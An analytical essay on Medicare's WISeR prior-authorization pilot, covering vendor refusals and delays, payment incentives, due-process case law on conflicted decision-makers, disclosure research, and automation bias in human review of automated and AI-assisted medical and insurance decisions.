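EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. In September, EFF (2026) published about 1,000 pages of them, including weekly status reports and complaints from doctors. EFF is a critic of the pilot, but most of its figures come from Medicare's own reports. Two vendors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* puts a Washington contractor's approval rate up to March 30 at 47%. It comes from the Center for Health & Democracy Education Fund, an advocacy group that wants to end the pilot.

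KFF found that traditional Medicare's older prior authorization programme refused 22.9% of requests, and that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 7.7% in 2024. None of these reviewers earns a fee for each refusal, but Medicare Advantage insurers do keep the money they don't spend on treatment. Their refusal rate is probably lower because they require approval for many services, including routine ones that they nearly always approve, whereas the older Medicare programme covers a short list of services that CMS suspects are overused. WISeR also covers a list of this kind, so 22.9% is the better comparison.

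Virtix's refusal rate was more than twice that. The difference needs explaining, but it does not prove that Virtix refused too much. The treatments are different, doctors were still learning what to send, and a request refused as incomplete in February may have been approved in March. If the totals include resubmissions, one patient can account for several refusals. Reviewers with no stake in the outcome would have to read the same files to show how many refusals were wrong.

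Delays are better documented. Vendors are supposed to answer requests within three days, but EFF found that they missed this limit for many of them. According to one status report, a request had gone unanswered for 83 days. CMS wrote to four of the six vendors between early February and mid-March. The table summarises Hanson's account of the letters and the companies' written replies.

| Vendor | What CMS raised | The company's reply |
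|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 requests were awaiting a decision letter, some after 23 days | It took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | It blamed technical problems after a late start and said they had not affected clinical review |
| Virtix, Washington | Decision letters were blank or incomplete, and there were "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the released records |
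| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its website for requests was still not working after a month's extension | None in the released records |

The letters are evidence that CMS actively supervised the contractors. It set deadlines and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments. Three of the four letters mainly concern administration, and CMS questioned the refusals themselves only in its letter to Virtix. As Hanson points out, none of the letters establishes that a patient lost necessary care.

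Evidence of harm comes mostly from doctors and hospitals. In April the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals, which reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, released the results. The survey cannot give a reliable average for the pilot, because it covered few hospitals in only one state and hospitals lose income when treatment falls. However, the long waits it describes are consistent with CMS's own records. Doctors in Ohio also said in a feedback survey that patients had cried in pain while waiting for decisions.

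### The fall in treatment

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of the pilot's effect on treatment as a research letter in *JAMA* in October 2026. They used electronic health records from more than 2,198 hospitals and 49,300 clinics to count, for each state and month, the visits in which traditional Medicare patients received one of the pilot's treatments. They then compared the change in the six pilot states, from 2024–2025 to the first half of 2026, with the change in the rest of the country over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affected all the states equally.

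According to HealthDay, epidural injections fell by 109.6 visits a month (15.0%) relative to the other states, and the remaining treatments fell by 56.3 visits (19.5%). Combining the two results gives an overall fall of about 16%, close to the figure for injections because they are by far the largest group. Some press reports put the overall fall at about 20%.

To check whether something other than the approval requirement had reduced treatment in the pilot states in 2026, the researchers looked at procedures that Medicare had planned to include but then left out. Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First*, which relays a summary from the University of Minnesota, reports no real drop in those procedures. A general decline in elective treatment would probably have reduced them too, so the approval requirement is the most likely cause.

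The same comparison cannot show how the requirement worked. Treatment can fall because a vendor refuses a request or decides late, because a doctor chooses not to ask, or because a patient gives up after the first refusal. The records also don't show which patients avoided a useless injection and which remained in pain without treatment. Virtix alone refused more than half of its requests, so a fall of 15% across six states suggests that many of the early refusals and delays did not end in lost treatment. Some doctors probably succeeded when they asked again, as Badalamente's did.

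The fall in injections shrank from roughly 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, according to Money Talks News, while the fall for the other treatments shrank only from 21% to 18%. Injections may have recovered because vendors cleared their backlogs and doctors learned what documents to send. Some of the second-quarter injections may also have been delayed from the first.

Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, funded the study. One of the researchers disclosed ties to it, and the other disclosed ties to Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, an insurer. The funding and these ties are a reason to want others to repeat the analysis, but the result does not support the view, which insurers would presumably favour, that the missing treatment was waste.

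### The fee or the rushed launch

Paying for refusals does not explain the delays well, although critics tend to blame it for everything that went wrong. A vendor earns nothing while a request is pending and loses quality points for being late, so a company that cared only about its fee would refuse quickly.

The rushed launch explains the delays better than the payment for refusals does. CMS started the pilot about six months after announcing it, despite warnings that companies and doctors needed longer. About a month before the start, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was not fully tested and would lack some functions. It planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Even so, doctors in Ohio were complaining of long waits in March. A company that planned to approve every request was not delaying patients in order to refuse them, and it would have earned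 no fee from those approvals. A vendor on a fixed fee would probably have caused much the same delays with the same deadline.

The method of payment may still have contributed a little. Vendors pay for their own reviewers, which gives them a reason to hire too few, but a contractor paid a fixed sum per request has the same reason.

The fee is a more plausible cause of refusals than of delays, though the evidence for it is thin. In its letter to Virtix, CMS questioned whether the company was following the pilot's guidance, but not whether it was refusing requests for the money. All six vendors work under the same terms, and one planned to refuse nobody for a while, so the fee alone cannot explain why Virtix refused so many requests. Its clinicians may have read the coverage rules more strictly, its software may have missed documents, or doctors in Washington may have sent worse files. The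 fee may still have given Virtix less reason to look into problems like these.

At least part of the early fall in injections seems to have come from the launch, since the fall shrank by more than half between March and April while the payment rate stayed the same. The steadier drop in other treatments is harder to interpret. Many of these cost more than an injection, so a vendor gains more by refusing them, but they may also be more wasteful.

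CMS could test whether the fee influences decisions by comparing treatments with different prices. It could ask clinicians with no stake in the result to review a random sample of each vendor's files, without telling them what the vendor decided. If the fee is distorting decisions, the vendors should be stricter than these clinicians, and the gap should be widest for borderline requests with high benchmarks. Mistakes from a rushed launch should be about as common for cheap treatments as for expensive ones. CMS already audits decisions, so it is entitled to see the files it would need.

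EFF also asked for any tests of the vendors' software for accuracy, bias or invented information. EFF's published index of records lists the vendors' agreements, applications from 66 companies, and estimates by Medicare's actuaries of the pilot's potential impact, but no such tests. CMS is still releasing records, so some tests may yet appear. Until they do, nobody outside CMS and the companies can tell what share of the refusals the software makes or how often it is wrong.

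### An earlier contingency fee

Medicare has paid for refusals before. Since a trial that began in 2005, it has used *recovery auditors*. These are private companies that look for mistaken payments to hospitals and other providers and keep a share of what Medicare gets back. In the early years of the national programme, the share was between 9% and 12.5% for most claims, at most half the rate in WISeR. As in WISeR, the auditors had to return their fee if the provider won an appeal.

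The auditors concentrated on short hospital stays. They often accepted that the patient needed treatment but argued that the hospital should have provided it as outpatient care, for which Medicare pays less. Hospitals had the staff and the financial motive to appeal. The Government Accountability Office (2016), Congress's audit agency, reported in *Opportunities Remain to Improve Appeals Process* that appeals reaching the third level of Medicare's system rose from 41,733 in the 2010 fiscal year to 432,534 in 2014. Judges were supposed to decide these appeals within 90 days but fell years behind. In 2014 CMS offered to settle many of the hospitals' cases for 68% of the disputed amount.

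Not all of the backlog came from the auditors, but it shows what can happen when the main penalty for a wrongful refusal is having to return the fee. CMS later made auditors wait for their fee until a dispute had passed the second level of appeal, and limited how many records they could request if too many of their refusals were overturned at the first level. It also changed the rule that had caused many of the disputes, so that from October 2013 a stay that a doctor expected to last past two midnights would generally count as inpatient care.

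The best study of the recovery auditors is more favourable to contingency fees than the evidence so far. *Monitoring for Waste* (2024), by the economist Maggie Shi, compares hospitals near the borders between auditing regions, where similar hospitals faced very different amounts of auditing. Each dollar that Medicare spent on the audits saved it $24 to $29. Most of the savings came from admissions that hospitals stopped making because they expected an auditor to object, rather than from money they paid back.

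Shi also looked for harm to the patients whom hospitals stopped admitting, and found no evidence of it. She compared people who came to an emergency department just before midnight with people who came just after. Under the two-midnight rule, hospitals ran a greater risk of an audit if they admitted the later arrivals, who needed a longer stay to reach a second midnight. Hospitals spent more on administration, mostly at the start, and some of the money went on technology to help them judge whether an admission was necessary.

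Shi's result is the strongest evidence in favour of WISeR's approach. It shows that reviewers who gain from refusals can deter wasteful care without measurable harm, and that a large fall in treatment doesn't by itself mean patients are suffering. It also counts against the view that a contingency fee must produce bad decisions.

The comparison with WISeR has important limits. The auditors reviewed care that patients had already received, and a hospital that feared an audit could usually still treat a patient without a formal admission. In WISeR, the refusal comes before treatment, and the patient may get no treatment at all. Hospitals also stood to lose money from every refusal by the auditors, so they had a reason to challenge the bad ones, and they had the lawyers and records to do it. A doctor whose request for an injection is refused loses one fee and can treat somebody else, so has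 less reason to challenge the refusal. Shi's study also measures the overall effect of the audits, and does not compare auditors on a contingency fee with auditors on a salary.

### Legal status and funding

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain Medicare claims to the vendors. It also found that CMS should have submitted the document to Congress for review before it took effect. The pilot continued, and in July the Senate voted 50–46, along party lines, against taking up Senator Ron Wyden's resolution to repeal it.

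Some Republicans have also opposed the pilot. In June the Republican-led House appropriations committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money from WISeR and any similar programme in traditional Medicare. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. As of mid-November 2026, that law was due to expire on December 11, and Democrats were due to take control of both chambers on January 3. The next spending bill could therefore end the pilot before evaluators have determined whether the treatment patients went without was wasteful.

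CMS has left open the possibility of adding companies, states and treatments. According to EFF, a planning document from June 2025 discussed services that would require much more urgent decisions from vendors, including air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans. The director of the CMS centre in charge of the pilot said in June 2026 that the centre was not considering any changes to the list.

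## When a decision-maker may profit from the decision

The pilot, whose future depends on Congress, raises an old legal question about when someone may decide a matter if they stand to gain from the outcome. The maxim that nobody should be a judge in their own cause comes from English common law. James Madison's reason for it was that a man's interest "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity", a passage the majority quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co* (2009). Almost every decision-maker has some interest in something, so judges have had to work out which interests are serious enough to matter.

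### The village mayors

The leading American case dates from Prohibition. North College Hill, Ohio, had 1,104 inhabitants, but state law let its mayor try alcohol cases from anywhere in a county of more than half a million people. Village detectives found the suspects, and the mayor tried them without a jury. He collected costs only from the people he convicted, which earned him about $100 a month on top of his salary. When a majority of the village's voters petitioned against the arrangement, he replied that he would keep his "liquor court" going if the village needed the money.

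The mayor of an Ohio village convicted a man named Tumey of possessing liquor, fined him $100 and kept $12 in costs for himself. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Chief Justice Taft held that a trial violates the Constitution's guarantee of due process if the judge has a "direct, personal, substantial pecuniary interest" in convicting. More generally, no procedure may offer "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to relax the burden of proof. Taft also objected that the mayor, who was responsible for the village's finances, imposed fines that paid for village improvements.

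This test does not depend on how the particular judge behaved. Taft accepted that some mayors would never let $12 affect their judgement. Ohio argued that Tumey was clearly guilty and had received the minimum fine, but Taft replied that Tumey had a right to an impartial judge whatever the evidence against him. A patient protected by a similar rule could object to a reviewer's fee without having to prove that the refusal was wrong.

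The mayor of Monroeville, another Ohio village, kept none of the money from his court. He fined a driver $50 for each of two traffic offences. From 1964 to 1968, his court supplied between 37% and 51% of the village's annual income, and the village hired a consultant when new legislation threatened this revenue. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that responsibility for the village's budget could tempt a mayor just as a personal fee could. The village pointed out that the driver could have a new trial in a higher court. Justice Brennan answered that nothing suggested the chance of a reversal would weaken the incentive to convict, and that the driver was entitled to a neutral judge "in the first instance".

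Justice White dissented because he was not willing to assume that mayors would break their oaths often enough to justify a general ban. He would have examined each case separately. His approach would let honest mayors keep hearing cases, but a defendant would have to prove what the mayor was thinking.

### Remote gains and indirect debts

A small and uncertain gain does not disqualify an official. A regional official of the U.S. Labor Department fined Jerrico, which managed about 40 restaurants, $103,000 for breaking child labour rules more than 150 times. The department used such penalties to cover its enforcement costs, so Jerrico argued that the official had a reason to impose large ones. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Marshall v. Jerrico, Inc.* (1980). Nobody's salary depended on the penalties, which came to less than 1% of the agency's budget. Each year the agency returned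 more unspent money to the Treasury than it collected in penalties. The official's region could gain only if the national office chose to share the money, his superiors approved more spending and a judge upheld the extra penalties.

The Court also thought that the official resembled a prosecutor more than a judge. He alleged a violation, but an employer that objected received a full hearing before an administrative law judge whose office got none of the money. In Jerrico's case, that judge cut the fine to $18,500. The law allows prosecutors to be zealous, and the Court left open how large a financial interest they may have. It contrasted the case with *Connally v. Georgia* (1977), in which it had struck down a system that paid justices of the peace for issuing search warrants but not for refusing them.

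In *Caperton*, the judge's interest was a debt of gratitude. A West Virginia jury had ordered the coal company Massey to pay $50 million. Before the appeal, Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help a lawyer named Brent Benjamin win election to the state's highest court, more than all of Benjamin's other supporters spent together. Benjamin won, refused three times to step aside from the case, and twice joined 3–2 majorities that overturned the award.

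The U.S. Supreme Court ruled by 5–4 that Benjamin should have withdrawn. Justice Kennedy argued that the law needs an objective test of the risk of bias, because judges can misread their own motives and nobody else can easily check them. He did not claim that Benjamin was biased. The Court's *In re Murchison* (1955) had already described the law's aim as preventing "even the probability of unfairness". Chief Justice Roberts objected in his dissent that a test based on probability was too vague to tell judges when to withdraw. Kennedy compared what Blankenship had done to choosing the judge in one's own case, a useful comparison for any company that chooses who reviews its refusals.

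### The insurers that judged Medicare claims

Medicare hired private companies to judge claims long before WISeR. By 1980, insurers known as carriers, such as Blue Shield of California, were handling 158 million claims a year for doctors' services and similar care. They decided, among other things, whether a treatment was medically necessary. A patient could ask a second employee of the carrier to reconsider a refusal. If at least $100 was at stake, the patient could then have a hearing before an officer the carrier had chosen, and nobody reviewed that officer's decision.

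William McClure claimed the cost of an air ambulance, but a hearing officer allowed only part of it because a closer hospital would have been suitable. McClure and two other patients sued, and a federal district court agreed that the hearings were unfair. The carrier had already refused a claim twice by the time it reached a hearing. The hearing officers earned money only when the carrier called on them, and five of Blue Shield's seven past and present hearing officers were its current or former employees.

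In *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed this judgment. Justice Powell presumed that hearing officers are unbiased unless a challenger shows a conflict of interest or some other specific reason to disqualify them. He reasoned that the officers' ties to the carriers would matter only if the carriers had something to gain, which the patients had not shown. The carriers paid claims out of federal funds, the government paid the officers, and the carriers' contracts bound them to federal standards. Medicare had also warned carriers to control excessive treatment, but Powell saw this only as evidence that Medicare took seriously its duty to pay valid claims and no others.

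Powell also wanted evidence for the suggestion that officers would be loyal to the company that chose them. The available figures gave it little support. Between 1975 and 1978, hearing officers wholly or partly reversed 42% to 51% of the decisions that patients brought to them. These figures exclude refusals that patients did not challenge, but they show that the officers often disagreed with the carriers.

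### The insurer that pays its own claims

The due process cases bind governments and those who act for them, but not a private insurer that applies its own policy, or a lender or vehicle maker that uses its own system. A 1974 statute, ERISA, partly fills this gap for many Americans insured through a private employer. It requires those who run benefit plans to act solely in the interests of the people the plans cover, and lets members challenge a denied claim in federal court.

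Wanda Glenn, who worked for the retailer Sears, had a heart condition that caused fatigue and shortness of breath. The insurer MetLife administered and funded Sears's disability plan. It paid her benefits for 24 months and sent her to a law firm that helped her claim federal disability benefits. A federal judge found that she could not do any job available in significant numbers, and MetLife received three-quarters of her backdated federal payments. MetLife then decided that she could do sedentary work and refused to continue her benefits.

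In *Metropolitan Life v. Glenn* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company has a conflict of interest if it both decides claims and pays them. MetLife had argued that an employer that sets up a benefit plan with such a company knows about the conflict and implicitly accepts it, and that customers and regulators will punish an insurer whose decisions are biased. Justice Breyer answered that accepting a conflicted decision-maker does not remove the need to check its decisions later. He added that an employer buying insurance for other people may care more about low premiums than about accurate decisions.

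Courts nevertheless review many of these refusals leniently, because the plan gives the insurer discretion. Breyer kept that approach, since full review of most refusals would have been a large burden. He cited an estimate that 1.9 million people a year had health claims refused under ERISA plans, whereas the federal courts received only 257,507 civil cases in total in 2007. He treated the conflict as one factor for a judge to weigh, which could decide a close case. It matters more if the insurer has a history of biased decisions, and may hardly matter if the insurer separates its claims staff from those interested in its finances or penalises inaccurate decisions regardless of who benefits.

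Glenn won because there were other problems besides MetLife's conflict of interest. MetLife had profited from the finding that she could not work and then ignored it. It had also emphasised a medical report that favoured refusal and failed to give its own experts all the evidence. Justice Kennedy agreed with Breyer's framework but thought MetLife should have had a chance to show what safeguards it used.

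Roberts would have considered the conflict only if there was evidence that it had affected the decision. Justice Scalia argued that a reasonable decision remains reasonable even if the person who made it had a conflict. This is true of a single decision, but a conflict can also change how many claims are refused overall. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 borderline claims on which reasonable reviewers could disagree. A neutral insurer refuses 500 of them, while one that wants to save money refuses 900. All 900 refusals may be reasonable, so a judge who sees only one file cannot detect that the insurer's interest left 400 more people without payment.

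Breyer's approach could take such a pattern into account, but only if the patient can prove it. Software could make proof easier, because a company that keeps old versions and their settings has a record of any increase in its refusal threshold, though the patient would still need access to that record.

### Applying the tests to automated refusals

In all these cases, the justices considered how directly and how much the decision-maker gained, and what separated the person who decided from the money. None of the cases involved software or a fee for each refusal, so the table is based on an analogy with the justices' reasoning rather than on settled law.

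| | Medicare's carriers in 1982 | An insurer that uses its own system | A vendor in WISeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How direct is the gain?** | The patients showed none | The insurer keeps what it does not pay out | The vendor earns a share of the savings from each refusal |
| **How large is it?** | The patients showed none | The full cost of the treatment, though one claim is small beside the insurer's income | At most a quarter of the expected cost, but this is how the pilot pays its vendors |
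| **What separates the decider from it?** | Federal money paid for both the claims and the hearings | Whatever barriers the insurer sets up for itself | Review by clinicians, CMS audits and the loss of the fee after a successful appeal |

Like the carriers in *Schweiker*, a WISeR vendor does not pay for treatment itself. But the carriers won because nobody had shown that they gained from refusing, whereas a vendor earns a fee for refusing. That fee also looks large by both measures the Court has used, the amount of money and its share of income. The mayor's $12 is worth roughly $220 today, close to the $242.50 that a vendor would earn for refusing a $1,000 injection in the earlier example. Fines supplied at most about half of Monroeville's income, while a vendor's income from the pilot comes from refusals.

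The managers who set a vendor's threshold are in a similar position to the mayor of Monroeville, who earned nothing from his fines but was responsible for the village's revenue. The managers answer for the company's revenue, and this may still influence decisions even if the clinicians who review refusals receive a fixed salary and the software earns nothing.

The main argument for the vendor, drawn from *Jerrico*, is that it may be more like a prosecutor than a judge, because a patient or doctor can eventually appeal to somebody who earns no fee. The comparison is weak for two reasons. First, the official in *Jerrico* did not rule on disputed facts, whereas a vendor examines the evidence and decides whether a request meets the coverage rules. Second, once Jerrico objected, its penalty could not become final until a neutral judge had heard the case. A vendor's refusal can delay treatment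 immediately, and the doctor cannot appeal until after providing the treatment.

A court could still side with the vendor. It might decide that a request for payment needs less protection than a criminal trial, or that the audits and clinicians reduce the risk enough. The lower court in *Schweiker* described a patient's interest in these Medicare payments as considerable, but less precious than an interest in welfare benefits, and the Supreme Court was willing to assume this was right.

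The test in *Glenn*, which applies to private insurers, is weaker than the one in *Tumey*. An insurer may keep deciding claims that it would have to pay, and a court considers the conflict of interest only when someone sues. ERISA doesn't cover people who buy their own insurance, so they depend on their contract and other insurance law.

### Removing or neutralising the interest

Courts usually replace a disqualified judge with another judge. That is hard to copy in insurance, because every insurer saves money when it refuses a claim. Older courts faced a similar difficulty when every available judge had the same interest, and some then allowed the judge to sit. A legislature could require insurers to send disputed claims to outside reviewers, but an insurer that chose the reviewer would be doing roughly what Blankenship did, and a reviewer who hoped for more work would have a reason to please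 it. A regulator could avoid both problems by assigning the cases itself and paying the reviewers from a levy on all insurers.

Separating staff within a company costs less, but a barrier around the reviewers alone, like the one EviCore describes, still lets the company change which requests reach them. For automated decisions, the barrier must also protect the people who choose the threshold and the outcome that the software predicts.

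Another approach is to let the same person decide but pay them the same for either outcome. In *Tumey*, Taft noted that most states paid their minor courts whether or not they convicted. Virginia paid half the usual fee for an acquittal, which only reduces the temptation. If the fee for a conviction is $12, a judge still earns $6 more by convicting. A law of 1388 reduced the temptation further by paying English justices of the peace four shillings a day from a fund of fines. The accused paid into the fund after a conviction and the accuser paid after an acquittal, so the fund received money either way.

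Medicare could similarly pay its vendors a fixed amount for each request. This would remove the direct reward for refusing, but it would not reward careful work, and a vendor could increase its profit by spending less time on each file. Penalising errors whoever benefits from them, as Breyer suggests, would discourage such carelessness, as long as the penalties reflect the harm. In the earlier model, a wrongful refusal did four times as much harm as a wrongful payment, which put the neutral threshold at 20%. A reviewer who faced the same penalty for either error would refuse claims with less than a 50% chance of being valid. To restore the neutral threshold, the penalty for a wrongful refusal has to be four times the penalty for a wrongful payment. Auditors also have to check random samples for both kinds of error.

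Even a vendor on a fixed fee wants the payer to renew its contract. If the payer judges vendors by how much they save, the vendor still has some of the incentive that a savings-based fee would create.

### Disclosure

Disclosure is easier than either remedy, because the decision-maker keeps the interest and only has to reveal it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether disclosure protects people in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants saw a jar of coins briefly and from a distance, then estimated the coins' value with advice from someone who had examined the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. In some groups, participants learned that their adviser gained from a high estimate.

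Disclosure made the advice worse, because advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more when participants knew about the conflict. Participants discounted the advice, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, so they earned less than participants who had not been told about the conflict, and the advisers earned more. Advisers may have exaggerated more to offset the discount they expected, or because they felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

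Later experiments by members of the same group suggest that the effect depends on how disclosure works. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people trusted advice less after an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure was weaker if somebody else made the disclosure or if people could decide in private. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Many who knew they would have to disclose it turned it down, and their advice improved. So disclosure can help, mainly by discouraging conflicts that advisers can avoid.

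These experiments studied advice, which people are free to ignore. A patient in WISeR cannot discount a refusal, or choose another vendor after learning how this one earns its money. The deterrent effect is also unlikely there, because CMS made the contingency fee a condition of taking part in the pilot. Disclosure is more useful to people who can act on it, such as an employer choosing an insurer, a judge reviewing a refusal or a legislator deciding whether to fund the programme.

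### The SEC's attempt to go beyond disclosure

In July 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US brokers and investment advisers, proposed stricter rules for the software they use with investors. Under the proposal, a firm would have had a conflict of interest whenever its technology took into account an interest of the firm or its staff. If the conflict put that interest ahead of the investors', the firm would have had to eliminate or neutralise the effect. Telling investors about the conflict would not have been enough. For example, an app that ranked funds partly by how much they paid the firm might have had to stop using those payments.

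The rules defined a conflict much more broadly than the courts do, since the courts disregard trifling interests, but firms had to act only if their own interest came first. Firms objected that the rules covered so many kinds of technology that even ordinary spreadsheets could be included, and that firms would have to examine large numbers of harmless tools. They also argued that the law already dealt with conflicts through disclosure and other duties. The complaint about breadth was reasonable, but it supported covering fewer tools rather than relying on disclosure.

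The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with several others, and said it would publish a new one if it decided to return to the subject. Its existing rule for brokers, Regulation Best Interest, already goes beyond disclosure in places. Firms must reduce some conflicts and eliminate sales contests that reward staff for selling particular securities within a limited period.

The SEC's definition would need changes to work for insurance claims, because it could miss a refusal threshold that managers had raised to save money. A rule for claims would have to cover the threshold as well as the model. It could also be much narrower than the SEC's proposal, because an insurer knows which of its systems refuse claims and would not need to examine every spreadsheet.

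## Human review of automated decisions

Companies and regulators often answer worries about automated refusals by promising that a person will approve each one. WISeR has such a rule, and a growing number of laws require one. The argument for relying on a human reviewer has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The reviewer can detect the system's errors.
2. The reviewer has enough time and information to look for them.
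3. The reviewer is free to disagree with the system.
4. The reviewer pays no penalty for disagreeing.
5. Human review therefore protects people from the system's errors.

Researchers can test the first premise in experiments. The deployer largely determines whether the others hold, because it sets the reviewers' workload, instructions and pay.

### Whether reviewers detect errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a system's output when other evidence should have led people to reject it. Researchers first described it in aviation. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises, attributed it to people's limited attention. They give less of it to checking a system they expect to be right.

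In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict how defendants would behave if released before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone. They could not judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own, and the scores pushed their risk estimates up for Black defendants and down for white ones. Green later reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty systems look safe. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system.

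Green and Chen's participants were amateurs, but experts are vulnerable too. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

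More recent trials have used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored an average of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for doctors who received only correct advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors did not lower scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points. The trial had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

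Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied when doctors defer to an automated system. They built a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites its sources. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw the system's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

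In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the system was wrong. When doctors thought that none of the cited sources supported the system's answer, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random, so the cases with convincing sources may also have been harder. In insurance, a recommended refusal that quotes a coverage rule could similarly persuade a reviewer even if the rule doesn't apply to the patient.

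Some results are more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made an error by adopting a wrong AI answer in just 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%). However, the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so its wrong answers misled pathologists about 10% of the time. A low overall rate of such errors can reflect an accurate system more than a vigilant reviewer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and those of doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors had not simply copied the chatbot's assessments.

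The way recommendations are presented can also help reviewers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors worked with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which were deliberately wrong. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy score and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations, though the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. An insurer could give its reviewers similar warnings, but it would also decide when those warnings appeared.

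Human review does not necessarily produce better decisions overall than the system alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial with 50 doctors in which those with a language model scored 76% and those without one scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a 2026 trial by Everett and co-authors, doctors did better with AI than without it, but not clearly better than AI alone. The bail research also showed that people who override an algorithm often make its decisions worse. Reviewers are most useful when they have or can get information the system lacks. Written test cases rarely measure this benefit because they give the reviewer and the system the same facts.

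These experiments also studied doctors who were making diagnoses and had nothing to gain from the AI's errors. Claims reviewers decide whether to pay, often from a form, and may never hear what happened to the patient. In Becker's Payer Issues' *'Risks of supercharged flaws' persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*, the researchers note that no study has compared wrongful refusals in reviews with and without AI, and that human reviewers may feel pressure from their organisation to side with the tool.

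### Cigna's PxDx

A human reviewer can't reliably catch a wrong automated decision without opening the file. In March 2023 ProPublica and Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, software that Cigna used to compare the treatment on a medical bill with the diagnosis. If the two did not match on Cigna's list, the software marked the bill for refusal and a company doctor signed off, often on a large batch at once. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

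At about 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full-time for two months. A company therefore saves a lot of money by shortening reviews, in addition to whatever it saves by refusing claims.

Cigna replied that PxDx uses simple sorting rather than artificial intelligence and helps it pay doctors faster. It also said the reviews take place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of them. These claims may be true, but a patient can still be left with the bill, and a doctor can follow even simple software without checking the claim.

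A stronger defence would be that some refusals need no medical judgement. If a policy plainly excludes a vitamin test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor may have nothing to add by spending an hour on the claim instead of 1.2 seconds. But then the doctor's signature does not protect patients, who depend on the list being right. Someone would have to check the list against the policy and the medical evidence, and give patients an easy way to report a mistaken diagnosis code.

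Cigna is also defending a lawsuit over PxDx. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* reports that the complaint alleges a rate of about one claim a second. Journalists got the 1.2-second figure from their reading of company records, and no court has made a finding on either figure.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

A reviewer with plenty of time may still have little freedom to disagree with an automated decision. The lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, is largely about whether reviewers were free to disagree with the tool. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022 and went into a nursing facility for rehabilitation. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth's private Medicare Advantage plan stopped paying after about 19 days because of the tool's prediction,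 and his family paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died.

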